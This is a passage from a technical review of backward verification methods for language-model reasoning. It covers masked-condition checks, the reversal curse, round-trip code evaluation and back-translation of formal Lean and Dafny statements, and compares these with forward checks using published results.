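Rewriting works because it turns the reversed problem into an ordinary forward one. A similar remedy works in planning, where a model finds a series of moves from a starting point to a goal. *Thinking Forward and Backward* (2024) found that models planned less successfully from the goal back to the start, and that it helped to swap the start and the goal so that the model could plan forward again. The paper suggests that models plan worse backward partly because they write text left to right and partly because of their training data.

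Ranaldi and Pucci (2025), in *Exploring Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models*, extended the tests to commonsense and medical questions, again with older models. In one of their arithmetic problems, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and then 15 miles before the end. Given the answer, 25 miles between the stops, the model has to recover the hidden 20. GPT-3.5 recovered 33.8% of the hidden numbers in GSM8K with a plain prompt, and 66.2% when it paraphrased the problem and reviewed its own work. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, GPT-4 answered 93.5% correctly but recovered only 67.9% of the hidden conditions. Paraphrasing and review raised its recovery rate to 82.6%.

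In their other test, Ranaldi and Pucci removed the final question and had the model rewrite it from the background information and an answer. Models scored much higher when the answer came with a chain of thought. But the score measured how similar in meaning the rewritten question was to the original, and they acknowledge that the text supplied to the model may have contained important parts of the original question. A high score therefore doesn't show that the model could tell a right answer from a wrong one.

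Writing a question from the answer alone is harder still, at least when the answer is a number. *Reverse Question Answering* (Balepur, Gu and colleagues, 2024) gave 16 models an answer and accepted any question that it correctly answered. When the answer was a whole number between 100 and 999, the models were far less accurate at writing questions than at answering them, by more than 80 percentage points for some. When the answer was a name or other text, they were slightly better at writing questions in 31 of 32 comparisons. It is easy to think of a question about a famous person, but a question about a number requires a calculation that gives exactly that number.

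GPT-4 once had to write a question with the answer 488, and it asked for the sum of the first eight prime numbers. It then answered its own question correctly, with 77. Claude 3 Opus answered its own faulty questions correctly in about a third of cases. The faulty questions often involved several steps, while valid ones tended to need a single calculation or fact. These results show that a mismatch can come entirely from the backward step. However, the models had only an answer to work from, so the results are weak evidence about recovering one hidden number from an otherwise complete question.

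More recent models are much better at recovering hidden numbers. Zhao and colleagues tested 20 open models on the original and reversed versions of their problems, with ten attempts at each problem. The table shows the change in accuracy for six of these models. MATH-500 consists of competition problems, and AgentCoMa combines arithmetic with everyday knowledge.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AgentCoMa |
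|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled), 32B | 96.6 → 96.5% | 69.0 → 74.2% | 75.0 → 60.5% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 95.0 → 96.1% | 79.0 → 75.5% | 59.8 → 56.1% |
| Qwen3, 32B | 84.1 → 84.7% | 62.2 → 64.5% | 74.9 → 61.9% |
| Nemotron, 32B | 93.2 → 89.0% | 54.4 → 47.8% | 71.3 → 43.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 52.1 → 41.4% | 29.7 → 31.6% | 15.2 → 14.2% |
| Mistral, 7B | 28.2 → 19.0% | 14.9 → 11.8% | 18.3 → 14.8% |

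On GSM8K, 15 of the 20 models did worse on the reversed problems, but the eight that solved more than 90% of the originals lost at most 4.2 points. The general drop that Deb and colleagues reported has largely disappeared on grade-school arithmetic, but not on AgentCoMa. The screening makes the reversed problems somewhat easier than those in a real backward check, where the hidden number may be irrelevant to the answer.

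A model can solve about as many reversed problems as originals and still reject many right answers, because it may solve different problems in the two directions. On MATH-500, the models solved 51.7% of the originals and 53.9% of the reversed problems, judged by the majority of their attempts. But in 13.5% of cases, a model solved the original and failed the reversed version, so a backward check would reject about a quarter of the right answers. The same calculation gives about 19% for grade-school problems in English and just over half for the 2024 AIME, a much harder competition, although that set had only 28 problems. A failed recovery is therefore weakest as evidence on the hardest problems, where a reliable check would be most useful.

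Sometimes the models gave the original answer to the reversed problem. In one case, the original answer was 20 and the hidden number was −1. The model correctly calculated that 100 − 101 = −1, wrote that a number of feet could not be negative, and then gave a false calculation that ended in 20.

This happened in only 1.4% of attempts at the reversed GSM8K problems, but in 5.7% when Zhao and colleagues skipped the rewriting and added a request for the hidden number to the masked question. That unrewritten version is very similar to FOBAR's template, which also leaves two questions in the prompt, so the model may answer the wrong one.

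Zhao and colleagues suspect that models have memorised some of the original problems with their answers, because the habit was rarer on newer benchmarks. They call this evidence suggestive rather than conclusive. The models could also be repeating a number from the prompt, since the reversed problem states the original answer as a fact.

Models of the same family also tended to fail on the same reversed problems. For each pair of models, Zhao and colleagues listed the problems that each model solved only in the original direction, then divided the number of problems on both lists by the number on at least one. This overlap averaged 0.28 for models of the same family and 0.16 for models of different families. If a second model does the backward step, this is a reason to choose one from another family.

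### Facts that a model recalls in only one direction

In a word problem, the prompt contains everything the model needs for the backward step. But for a factual question, the model has to recall the hidden item from its training, and it may have learned the fact in only one direction, a problem researchers call the reversal curse. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that is trained on the statement that Alice's husband is Bob but cannot identify Bob's wife.

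The reversal curse persists under ordinary next-word training. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models this way on invented facts, and accuracy stayed near zero on facts the models had seen in only one direction. Other training methods can reduce the problem, but the models still appeared to store the two directions as separate entries. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) traces the failures to word order in the training text rather than to difficulty understanding inverse relations such as husband and wife.

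The largest models have a milder form of this problem. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may name the club when asked about Oasis, yet fail to name the band when asked about the club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could reproduce 95% to 98% of the facts when prompted with the original context, but without reasoning first, they could not reliably answer questions about 25% to 33% of them. Reverse questions were harder than direct ones, except in multiple-choice form, where the models recognised the right answer equally well in both directions.

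A failed recovery on a factual question may therefore show only that the model cannot retrieve the fact in the reverse direction. Letting the model reason before answering should make such false rejections less common. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly, with especially large gains on reverse questions. Offering the hidden item among several options, as FOBAR does with words, should also help.

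## Do backward checks catch errors that forward checks miss?

A backward check is worth adding to a forward one only if it rejects wrong answers that the forward check accepts. Higher accuracy alone doesn't show that it does, since a second attempt at a problem often raises accuracy too.

### What a fair test needs

Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers, of which a forward check rejects 60 and a backward check rejects 50. These totals don't show how many errors only the backward check catches, because both checks may reject mostly the same answers.

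| | Large overlap | Small overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both checks reject | 45 | 20 |
| Only the forward check rejects | 15 | 40 |
| Only the backward check rejects | 5 | 30 |
| Neither rejects | 35 | 10 |

Suppose a forward check catches 60 of 100 errors. A backward check might catch only five more if the two overlap heavily, or 30 more if they overlap little. A fair test would run both checks on the same answers and report how many errors were caught by both, by only the forward check, by only the backward check, and by neither. It would report the same four counts for right answers, because a check that rejected everything would catch all 100 errors and still be useless.

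The two checks should also use the same amount of computation. Running a forward check twice usually catches more errors than running it once, so adding a backward check has to help more than repeating the forward check. *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution* (2026), which is not about backward checks despite its title, shows how much such a control can matter. It took votes among seven answers to mathematical problems and replaced one answer with a strong verifier's. If the leading answer was at least three votes ahead, the replacement could not change the winner. In the remaining 158 of 570 votes, the replacement raised accuracy by 15 points. But an extra answer from the same source as the others raised accuracy by 4.5 points, so nearly a third of the gain may have been possible without a verifier.

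*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) shows how to compare verification with voting at equal token use. Its verifier checks a solution step by step and either certifies the answer or declines to. It used about 116,000 tokens per problem, while one ordinary solution used about 6,100, so the fair comparison was with a vote over 19 solutions, or over eight if only the tokens that the models wrote count. The verifier's certified answers were right 87.6% of the time, compared with 82.9% for the answers accepted by the eight-solution vote. That vote accepted only 35 answers, so the difference amounts to fewer than two of them.

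### Gains over one chain of thought and over a vote

No known test of Self-Verification, FOBAR or ProCo measures whether backward checks catch errors that forward checks miss. The papers that introduced these methods report how often each one gets the right answer, and how well it does by comparison depends heavily on which method it is compared with.

Weng and colleagues tested Self-Verification with code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022. They added it both to an ordinary chain of thought and to a majority vote, where it chose between the two most popular answers.

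| | One chain | With Self-Verification | Vote | Vote with Self-Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 60.81% | 65.14% | 78.00% | 78.32% |
| AddSub | 82.78% | 86.33% | 91.64% | 92.03% |
| SingleEq | 91.01% | 93.40% | 96.78% | 96.85% |
| MultiArith | 96.13% | 99.15% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| AQuA | 45.30% | 47.95% | 52.01% | 52.25% |
| SVAMP | 75.87% | 76.99% | 86.77% | 86.94% |

The average gain is 2.8 points over one chain and 0.2 points over a vote. On GSM8K, the gain over a vote is about four questions out of 1,319. The comparison with one chain favours Self-Verification because it had five candidate answers to choose from. Voting without a backward check raised accuracy on GSM8K by 17 points, four times as much as Self-Verification did.

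The method also needs a capable model. With the older code-davinci-001, which solved only 13.84% of the GSM8K questions, Self-Verification raised accuracy to 13.92%.

Weng and colleagues also examined contested questions, where the five candidates included the right answer and at least one wrong one. On the 601 contested questions in GSM8K, the backward check picked the right answer 58.9% of the time, compared with 53.4% for a single chain written by greedy decoding and 35.7% for a random choice. The lead over greedy decoding was larger on some easier datasets, at 17 points on AddSub and 24 on SingleEq, but it was less than one point on AQuA. The backward score therefore contains information about which answer is right. The analysis doesn't include a vote among the same five candidates, which would show whether the score contains any information that the vote doesn't.

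Jiang and colleagues compared FOBAR with a vote throughout. The table shows average accuracy on the same six datasets with ordinary chain-of-thought prompts. The last row shows their rerun of Self-Verification.

| | text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain | 76.6% | 82.7% | 90.6% |
| Vote | 81.4% | 85.5% | 91.1% |
| Backward score alone | 82.1% | 86.2% | 91.2% |
| FOBAR, both scores | 83.5% | 86.6% | 91.4% |
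| Self-Verification | 75.8% | 83.2% | 90.7% |

FOBAR's gain over the vote shrinks from 2.1 points with the weakest model to 0.3 with GPT-4. This is partly because stronger models leave fewer errors to fix, but the share of errors that FOBAR removed also fell, from 11% to 3%. On AQuA, FOBAR and the vote had identical accuracy with all three models. Either the backward scores changed almost no answers there, or they introduced as many errors as they corrected.

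Combining the vote with the backward score beat using either alone in every setting. This suggests that the two fail on partly different questions, since combining them would help little if they always failed on the same ones.

When Jiang and colleagues reran Self-Verification, it did worse than the vote with all three models, although Weng and colleagues had found small gains. Jiang and colleagues may have had less reason to tune a rival method. The design of the backward check also matters, and evidently can matter more than whether a method checks forward or backward. Self-Verification rewrites the question and, once two candidate answers remain, ignores how many votes each received. With text-davinci-003, it scored 6.3 points lower than FOBAR's backward score used alone, which differed from the vote by only 0.7 points.

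Jiang and colleagues also counted failures, using GPT-3.5 Turbo and prompts with longer worked examples. The vote answered 505 questions wrong. For 211 of these, no chain had reached the right answer, so no method of choosing among the candidates could have helped. For the other 294, at least one chain had reached the right answer, and FOBAR reduced the number of such failures to 240.

The reduction of 54 is about 18% of what a perfect choice would have achieved. It is a net figure, so FOBAR may have corrected more than 54 answers and made others wrong. On SingleEq, FOBAR failed on one more question than the vote did. Of the 54, 35 came from SVAMP and none from AQuA.

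### Would more votes do as well?

FOBAR used the same forward chains as the vote and added backward chains, which often outnumbered them, so the extra samples might explain the gain. Jiang and colleagues reply that the vote had stopped improving, so more forward chains would have added almost nothing. Their measurements support this for the models and datasets they used. The vote picks the model's most common answer, so more samples make little difference once that answer is clear.

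Voting over more samples can lower accuracy on hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared votes over 64 samples with single samples from small models. The vote was less accurate on most of the hard science problems, because the model's most likely answer was wrong and voting selected it more often than a single sample did. Neither the agreement among a few samples nor the model's uncertainty about its next word could identify the problems where voting would help. The paper did not test backward scores, which are a different kind of signal.

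The reply from Jiang and colleagues shows that extra votes would have been a poor use of the computation, but not that backward chains were the best use. With text-davinci-003, putting longer worked examples in the prompt raised the vote's accuracy from 81.4% to 83.2%, nearly as large a gain as FOBAR gave with the original prompts. FOBAR still added 1.8 points when used with the longer examples.

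The extra computation could also be used to check each solution forward. Jiang and colleagues report a small comparison with forward checking, based on a method by Ling and colleagues (2023) in which the model writes its solution in a structured format and then checks each step. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| | AddSub | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured solutions | 93.67% | 87.05% | 70.34% |
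| With the forward step check | 93.54% | 86.01% | 69.49% |
| With the backward score | 93.92% | 87.89% | 71.65% |
| With both | 93.92% | 87.19% | 70.86% |

The forward check lowered accuracy on all three datasets, while the backward score raised it with or without the forward check. This is the most direct evidence from the early papers that a backward check can help where a forward one doesn't. The effects are small, however. The backward score gained about 11 questions on GSM8K and three on AQuA. Jiang and colleagues also ran each experiment only once, and the two checks used different amounts of compute.

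### Against a model's own criticism

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, cast doubt on forward self-verification. According to Wu and colleagues' summary, they found that models struggle to correct their answers without help from people, tools or other models, and that a revised answer may be worse than the original. Wu and colleagues designed ProCo in response and mainly compare it with Self-Correct, which prompts a model to review its previous answer, find mistakes and revise it. The table shows results with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

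| | One chain | Self-Correct | ProCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.6% | 75.1% | 87.1% |
| AQuA | 51.3% | 48.7% | 65.2% |
| MATH | 37.9% | 27.6% | 41.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.9% | 65.9% | 75.5% |
| Natural Questions | 40.3% | 40.1% | 48.0% |
| TriviaQA | 69.2% | 71.3% | 78.7% |
| WebQ | 38.2% | 39.2% | 47.0% |
| HotpotQA | 28.0% | 29.0% | 33.0% |

The top three datasets are mathematical, CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, and the last four contain factual questions. Compared with Self-Correct, ProCo gained an average of 14.1 points in mathematics, 9.6 on everyday knowledge and 6.8 on factual questions. Self-Correct is a weak baseline, though, because it often made the answers worse, as Huang and colleagues would predict. Compared with keeping the first answer, ProCo gained 8.7 points in mathematics and 2.6 on everyday knowledge. The pattern was similar with GPT-4 on GSM8K, where one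 chain scored 95.5%, Self-Correct 91.5% and ProCo 97.6%.

Wu and colleagues also counted how often each method changed an answer for better or worse on GSM8K. ProCo turned wrong answers into right ones 8.2% of the time, and Self-Correct did so 7.6% of the time. But ProCo turned right answers into wrong ones only 2.5% of the time, compared with 9.1% for Self-Correct. The backward check's main advantage on this dataset was that it changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. It is unknown whether ProCo caught errors that Self-Correct missed, because the two methods may have corrected the same questions.

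A stronger forward method is Chain-of-Verification, in which the model writes questions about its answer, answers them, and revises the original answer based on the results. Wu and colleagues tested it only on the five non-mathematical datasets. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, ProCo scored two to five points higher on all five. On WebQ, Chain-of-Verification used about 4,200 tokens per question, three times as many as ProCo. This comparison favours the backward check, although ProCo also tells the model which answers to avoid.

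ProCo beat a majority vote on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA while using fewer tokens, but the vote had only three chains, so it could overrule the first answer only if the other two chains agreed on a different one. Xue and colleagues had already reached 70.8% on AQuA with ChatGPT by voting over 30 chains, compared with ProCo's 65.2%. The prompts and model versions were different, so this doesn't settle which method is better. FOBAR gained nothing over a vote on AQuA. ProCo gained 14 points there, but over a single chain, and Xue and colleagues' result suggests that voting might produce the same gain.

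### Both directions on the same answers

Evaluations of newer systems have compared forward and backward checking more directly, but these systems show the checker the whole question, so their backward checks don't recover anything hidden. No known study has tested masked-condition checks to choose or correct the answers of reasoning models from 2025 and 2026.

BiVerify comes closest to a matched comparison of backward and forward checks. Zou and colleagues collected 1,190 first answers to 170 competition problems from DeepSeek V4, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite models, some with extended reasoning switched on. Of these answers, 647 were wrong. They then ran the full system, a version with only the backward check and a version with only the forward check, all on the same answers and with the same limit on rounds.

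| | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 119 of 647 | 15 of 543 |
| Forward only | 210 of 647 | 22 of 543 |
| Both | 261 of 647 | 22 of 543 |

Using both directions fixed 51 more answers than the forward check alone without spoiling any more. The combined system had no extra rounds, so the gain probably doesn't come just from trying more often, though Zou and colleagues didn't equalise tokens. They also don't report how many answers both reduced versions fixed. If the combined system fixed exactly the answers that at least one reduced version could fix, the overlap would be 119 + 210 − 261 = 68, leaving 142 answers that only the forward check fixed and 51 that only the backward check fixed. But the combined system may have missed some of these and fixed others that neither version could fix alone.

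The forward check's lead comes mostly from models that had not reasoned at length. The next table shows the net change in right answers, calculated from the accuracies that Zou and colleagues report.

| | Backward only | Forward only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, thinking off | +11 | +81 | +81 |
| Three other models, thinking off | +66 | +86 | +117 |
| Three models, thinking on | +27 | +21 | +41 |

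GPT-5.4 mini without thinking got 39 of the 170 problems right at first. The forward check takes the model through the whole solution with the help of mathematical software, so it may have supplied the reasoning the model had skipped. With thinking on, the backward check did slightly better than the forward one, and both together did better still. These differences are small and come from single runs. The strongest model, DeepSeek V4 Flash with thinking, solved 151 problems before any checking and 151 after the full procedure.

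Zou and colleagues also report which checks each answer went through, which gives a rough count of the errors that neither direction caught. BiVerify immediately accepts an answer that passes the backward check and then the forward one. It accepted 421 answers this way, and about 81% were right, so around 80 wrong answers passed both checks at the first attempt. The other 567 wrong answers failed at least one check, but the system fixed only 261. More errors therefore survived because the model couldn't repair them than because the checks missed them. About 200 right answers also failed at least one check, but most were still right at the end, partly because BiVerify can revise a faulty check instead of the answer.

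The vote in this experiment was a weak baseline. It used three samples and averaged 43.6%, below the 45.6% of the first answers. BiVerify used 534,000 tokens per problem with DeepSeek V4 Flash, which would be enough for almost 90 votes at the proof-step study's figure of about 6,100 tokens per solution.

Comparisons with trained verifiers also need care. Jiang and colleagues report that FOBAR beat a trained verifier from 2021 by at least 14.8 points on GSM8K, but the verifier was choosing among answers from GPT-3, while FOBAR used stronger models. Even the weakest of these, text-davinci-003, scored 55.8% with one unchecked chain of reasoning, about the same as GPT-3 with its verifier. The gap is therefore almost no evidence about which way of checking is better.

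In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) made a better comparison by giving every verifier the same 128 solutions to each problem. They trained a four-billion-parameter model to check solutions forward, by following the steps from the question to the answer, and backward, by starting from the answer and looking for what would have to be true for that answer to hold. The final score is the average of the two judgements.

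| Verifier choosing among 128 solutions | MATH-500 | GSM8K | Gaokao 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both directions, 4B | 79.0% | 93.3% | 57.4% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | 70.2% | 95.4% | 54.3% | 46.7% |
| Skywork-V2, 8B | 53.8% | 87.6% | 39.7% | 36.7% |

The paper's headline result is a 25-point lead on MATH-500 over Skywork-V2, which scores whole solutions. The lead shrinks to nine points against Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which scores individual steps, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM scores higher than the paper's method on GSM8K.

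Forward and backward checks each did well alone, and using both did best. But using both took about 8,300 tokens, roughly twice the 4,100 for the forward judgement or the 4,200 for the backward one. Zhang and colleagues also found that accuracy rose when they ran the verifier more times on the same solution. A second forward judgement might therefore have produced some or all of the gain from adding a backward one, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

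### The errors that forward checks miss

Forward checks miss many errors that another kind of check could find. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten AI agents that carry out tasks through a computer's command line. The agents checked their finished work 99.5% of the time, and 93% of the errors they flagged were real, but many faulty results still passed. The agents also repaired only about half of the errors they detected, so better detection alone would bring only part of the possible benefit.

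Models are especially likely to miss their own errors. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had given them. The odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high if the answer was its own. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that, in advanced mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at spotting errors in its own work than in the work of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. According to *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), strong reasoning models gain least from checking themselves and most from a checker from another model family. The more two models' solutions resembled each other, the more likely one was to accept the other's wrong answers.

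A masked-condition check avoids one possible cause of this bias. The model receives the final answer without the reasoning behind it, so familiar-looking reasoning cannot affect the check. A wrong answer can still pass if the model makes the same mistake in both directions, such as taking a discount as a percentage of the wrong price. It is unknown how much each cause contributes to the bias, or how much of the bias a backward check would remove.

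A model's agreement with itself is not reassuring either. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten leading models produce something with a given property, such as an example of a concept, and then judge whether their output had that property. Models whose judgements agreed more often with their own output also repeated more of the clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. A model that nearly always passes its own backward checks could likewise be consistently wrong.

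Errors also get harder to find as models improve. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems and judge each other's solutions. The stronger the model that wrote a wrong solution, the less often the others rejected it. Problem difficulty had more effect on the judging of correct solutions, which verifiers recognised less reliably on hard problems. Results based on GPT-3.5's mistakes may therefore overstate how many of a current model's errors a backward check would catch. Forward checking is also improving. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* reports that training made even small models much more accurate judges of their own solutions, so a fair comparison today would need a forward checker trained in this way.

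The best argument for backward checks is that they may catch conditions that a solution leaves out. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in chains of thought about images and found that models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had the most trouble detecting omissions. *When Verification Fails* (2026) suggests that a model may check only the most noticeable requirement and accept an answer that meets it but violates another.

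A backward check could help with the problem about Mary's plants, in which ChatGPT forgot the 18 new plants and answered 40 instead of 58. A forward check that follows ChatGPT's steps finds no arithmetic error, since giving away one of the two plants on each of 40 ledges does leave 40. If the checker hides the 18, the model has to solve 80 + X − 40 = 40 and gets zero instead of 18, which exposes the mistake. The model is unlikely to overlook the new plants again because the question now asks for their number.

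Hiding the number of ledges works less well. It exposes the error only if the model counts the 18 new plants this time, which gives 22 ledges instead of 40. If the model leaves them out again, it gets 40 and the wrong answer passes. Self-Verification and FOBAR hide every number in turn, so one of their reversed problems asks for the number of new plants. ProCo hides only one number, which may be a different one.

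## Do backward checks work outside arithmetic?

ProCo's gains on factual questions suggest that backward checks can help outside arithmetic, but the comparison step is harder there. Code can check whether two numbers match, but a blank in a factual question can have several right answers, such as different novels by B. Traven, and two differently worded questions can mean the same thing. A language model usually has to judge these matches, and it can be wrong, as RCoT's one-step comparison showed.

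Programming and formal mathematics are good places to study this problem because they combine English with text that a computer can run or check. How much that helps depends on whether the question is written in that form or only the answer is.

### Rebuilding a program from its description

If the task is to describe a program, the question is itself a program, so a computer can compare it with a rebuilt version by running both. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness* (Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin, 2024) used this idea to evaluate models. A model receives a file with a few lines highlighted and describes those lines in at most 128 characters, which leaves little room to copy the code. The method replaces the lines with the description, written as a to-do comment, and the same model writes the missing code. The round trip succeeds if the completed file passes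 the project's unit tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and check the outputs.

The model writes three descriptions of each piece of code, then writes a program from each one. In one example, the highlighted lines kept count of recently seen items. One description left out the condition for running those lines, another was wrong, and the third led to working code, so the score was one third.

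Sometimes the model can rebuild the missing code from the surrounding file, without a useful description. To measure this, Allamanis and colleagues repeated the last step with a comment that read only "TODO: Implement."

lift = success rate with the description − success rate with the empty comment

On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, the PaLM 2-S model rebuilt 8.3% of the programs, but its lift was −0.2 points, so its descriptions did not help it rebuild them. DeepSeekCoder 33B rebuilt 40.2%, with a lift of 30.4 points.

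Across seven models, the round-trip score correlated at 0.96 with ordinary accuracy on the same problems. It therefore ranks models well, but the correlation doesn't show how reliably the score separates right descriptions from wrong ones.

Unit tests are also an imperfect check on correctness. Allamanis and colleagues sampled code from open-source projects, using only lines that the projects' tests ran. For about 40% of the samples, deleting the lines did not change the test results, and they discarded those samples. Tests that still pass when the code is missing are unlikely to catch a faulty version of it.

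### A success with a wrong description, and a failure with a right one

*QiMeng-CodeV-R1* (2025), a paper on generating code for hardware design, gives the example of a model that confuses multipliers with adders. Suppose the original program multiplies two numbers, so that 3 and 4 give 12, and the model describes it as adding them. When the model turns this description back into code, it makes the opposite mistake and writes a multiplier. The rebuilt program also returns 12, so the wrong description passes the check.

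As in the problem about the discounted shirt, the two errors cancel. A different model would probably write an adder in the second step, which would return 7 and expose the error. But the check would still miss the error if the only test inputs were 2 and 2, because an adder and a multiplier both return 4 for them.

The opposite failure occurred in *AfterVibe* (Paltenghi and Chandra, 2026), a study of 72 real code changes that developers made with an AI assistant. One change was to a tool that deletes leftover records. The old version tried to delete every possible record, while the new one first looks for records and deletes only those it finds. The developer summarized this correctly, but when a second AI agent had to write the change from the summary alone, its code passed neither of two tests and met only three of 12 conditions.

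The scoring formula gives three points for tests, two for conditions and one for a model's overall judgement:

score = 3 × share of tests passed + 2 × share of conditions met + 1 if the judgement is favourable

The summary scored 3 × 0 + 2 × 0.25 + 0 = 0.5 out of 6. For example, the developer hadn't mentioned that the tool must count failed reads separately from failed deletions, so the rebuilt code combined the two counts. A much longer specification, which a model had written from the code and the developer's conversation with the assistant, scored 6.

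Whether this counts as a false rejection depends on what the description is for. The summary was accurate enough to tell a colleague what had changed, but not detailed enough to reproduce the change. The model-written specifications averaged 5.06 over all 72 changes.

### When the question is in English

In programming tasks, the question is usually an English specification and the answer is a program. Min, Ding and colleagues (2023) tested this case in *Beyond Accuracy* with a method called IdentityChain. A model writes a program from a specification, describes that program, writes a second program from the description, and continues for five rounds. In each round, the method runs the old and new programs on the same inputs and compares their outputs. After the first program, it replaces informative function names such as "has_close_elements" with "func", because the name alone could reveal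 what the function does.

This comparison leaves out the original specification. If the first program is wrong, the model can describe it accurately, rebuild it with the same error and pass the check. Min and colleagues point out that a model can be consistent by preserving an error.

They report how many first programs were right, how many chains stayed consistent, and how many met both conditions. We can calculate from these figures how often chains that began with a wrong program stayed consistent. The table shows the results for 163 problems from HumanEvalPlus, a version of HumanEval with more tests.

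| Model | Right programs that survived five rounds | Wrong programs that survived five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 104 of 122 (85%) | 20 of 41 (49%) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 of 132 (73%) | 14 of 31 (45%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 66 of 117 (56%) | 16 of 46 (35%) |

Correct programs survived 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as incorrect ones, a slightly lower ratio than Jiang and colleagues found for hidden numbers. A GPT-4 program had a 75% chance of being correct before the check and an 84% chance if it survived all five rounds.

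To test the program against the specification, a checker would have to compare the model's description with the original English. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) avoids this comparison by having the model solve related versions of the task, including a partly inverted one, and checking whether the solutions are consistent. Partly inverting the task is similar to hiding a condition in a word problem. The method selected programs more reliably on two sets of programming problems, even when the model seldom wrote a correct program.

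### A valid proof of the wrong statement

In a formal language such as Lean, a computer checks every step of a proof. This rules out faulty reasoning, but someone first has to translate the English statement into the formal language, and the proof checker never uses the English.

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the danger with a program that should sort a list. Suppose the formal specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A computer can prove that a program meets this requirement even if the program ignores its input and returns an empty list. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

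The same thing can happen with a theorem. In an example from *Mathesis* (Yu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), a problem gives an equation for a sequence and asks for a proof that the sequence is arithmetic, meaning that consecutive terms always differ by the same amount. The model that translated the problem into Lean put this conclusion among the assumptions. The Lean version is easy to prove because it amounts to the claim that an arithmetic sequence is arithmetic.

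Such errors can be common. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), 87.2% of one system's translations were valid Lean, but a model judged only 57.7% faithful to the English. Human reviewers attributed 23.8 of the 29.5 percentage points between these figures to real translation errors. GPT-5.2, acting as the judge, rejected 54 translations by two newer models, but a review classified only four of those as translation errors. As translation improves, most rejections can be the judge's own mistakes.

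Even when the formal statement is right, a valid proof of it doesn't show that the written argument is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0 instead of 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof.

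Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the written proof needs four extra derivatives to bound a certain quantity, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and don't claim that the written proof is wrong. But they argue that the written proof still needs ordinary review because Lean checked a different argument. Translating a Lean proof back into English could help reviewers find such differences, like the mismatched factors in the polynomial example.

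### How often back-translation accepts a wrong statement

Back-translation is question reconstruction applied to formal statements. One model translates the formal statement into English without seeing the original English, and another model, the judge, compares the translation with the original. In an example from Amster and colleagues, a program should remove the first element of a list, but the formal specification removes the last one, so the list 5, 7, 9 becomes 5, 7 instead of 7, 9. The translating model described the result as all elements except the last, and the judge detected the mismatch.

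They tested this method, also called claimcheck, on 3,234 pairs of English and formal statements. They made most of the unfaithful pairs by damaging correct ones, for instance by negating a theorem or changing a number. About a third of all pairs contained harmless rewrites, such as an added double negation, so that a judge could not succeed just by detecting edits.

The table compares back-translation with a direct judge, which received the English and the formal statement together, with the same guidance about harmless rewrites. Dafny is a language for writing programs with specifications that a computer can check. Some of the figures are calculated from the paper's averages.

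| | Unfaithful statements accepted | Faithful statements rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Lean, direct judge | 4.1% | 29.5% |
| Lean, back-translation | 11.6% | 12.6% |
| Dafny, direct judge | 7.7% | 14.4% |
| Dafny, back-translation | 5.5% | 8.3% |

Back-translation had a better average than the direct judge in both languages, but in Lean it accepted almost three times as many unfaithful statements. If a Lean statement has a 50% chance of being faithful, passing back-translation raises that to 88%, while passing the direct judge raises it to 95%. The direct judge is therefore the better choice when the main concern is to avoid proving the wrong theorem.

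The method caught 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points fewer of the unfaithful statements when the model that wrote the back-translation could see the original English. Amster and colleagues expected this, because a model that has been shown what a specification should require tends to repeat it.

The benefit also depended on the judge. When the judge saw both the formal statement and the back-translation, weaker models scored up to 27 points higher than with a basic direct judgement. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest judge, the method scored within a point of a direct judgement with the same guidance.

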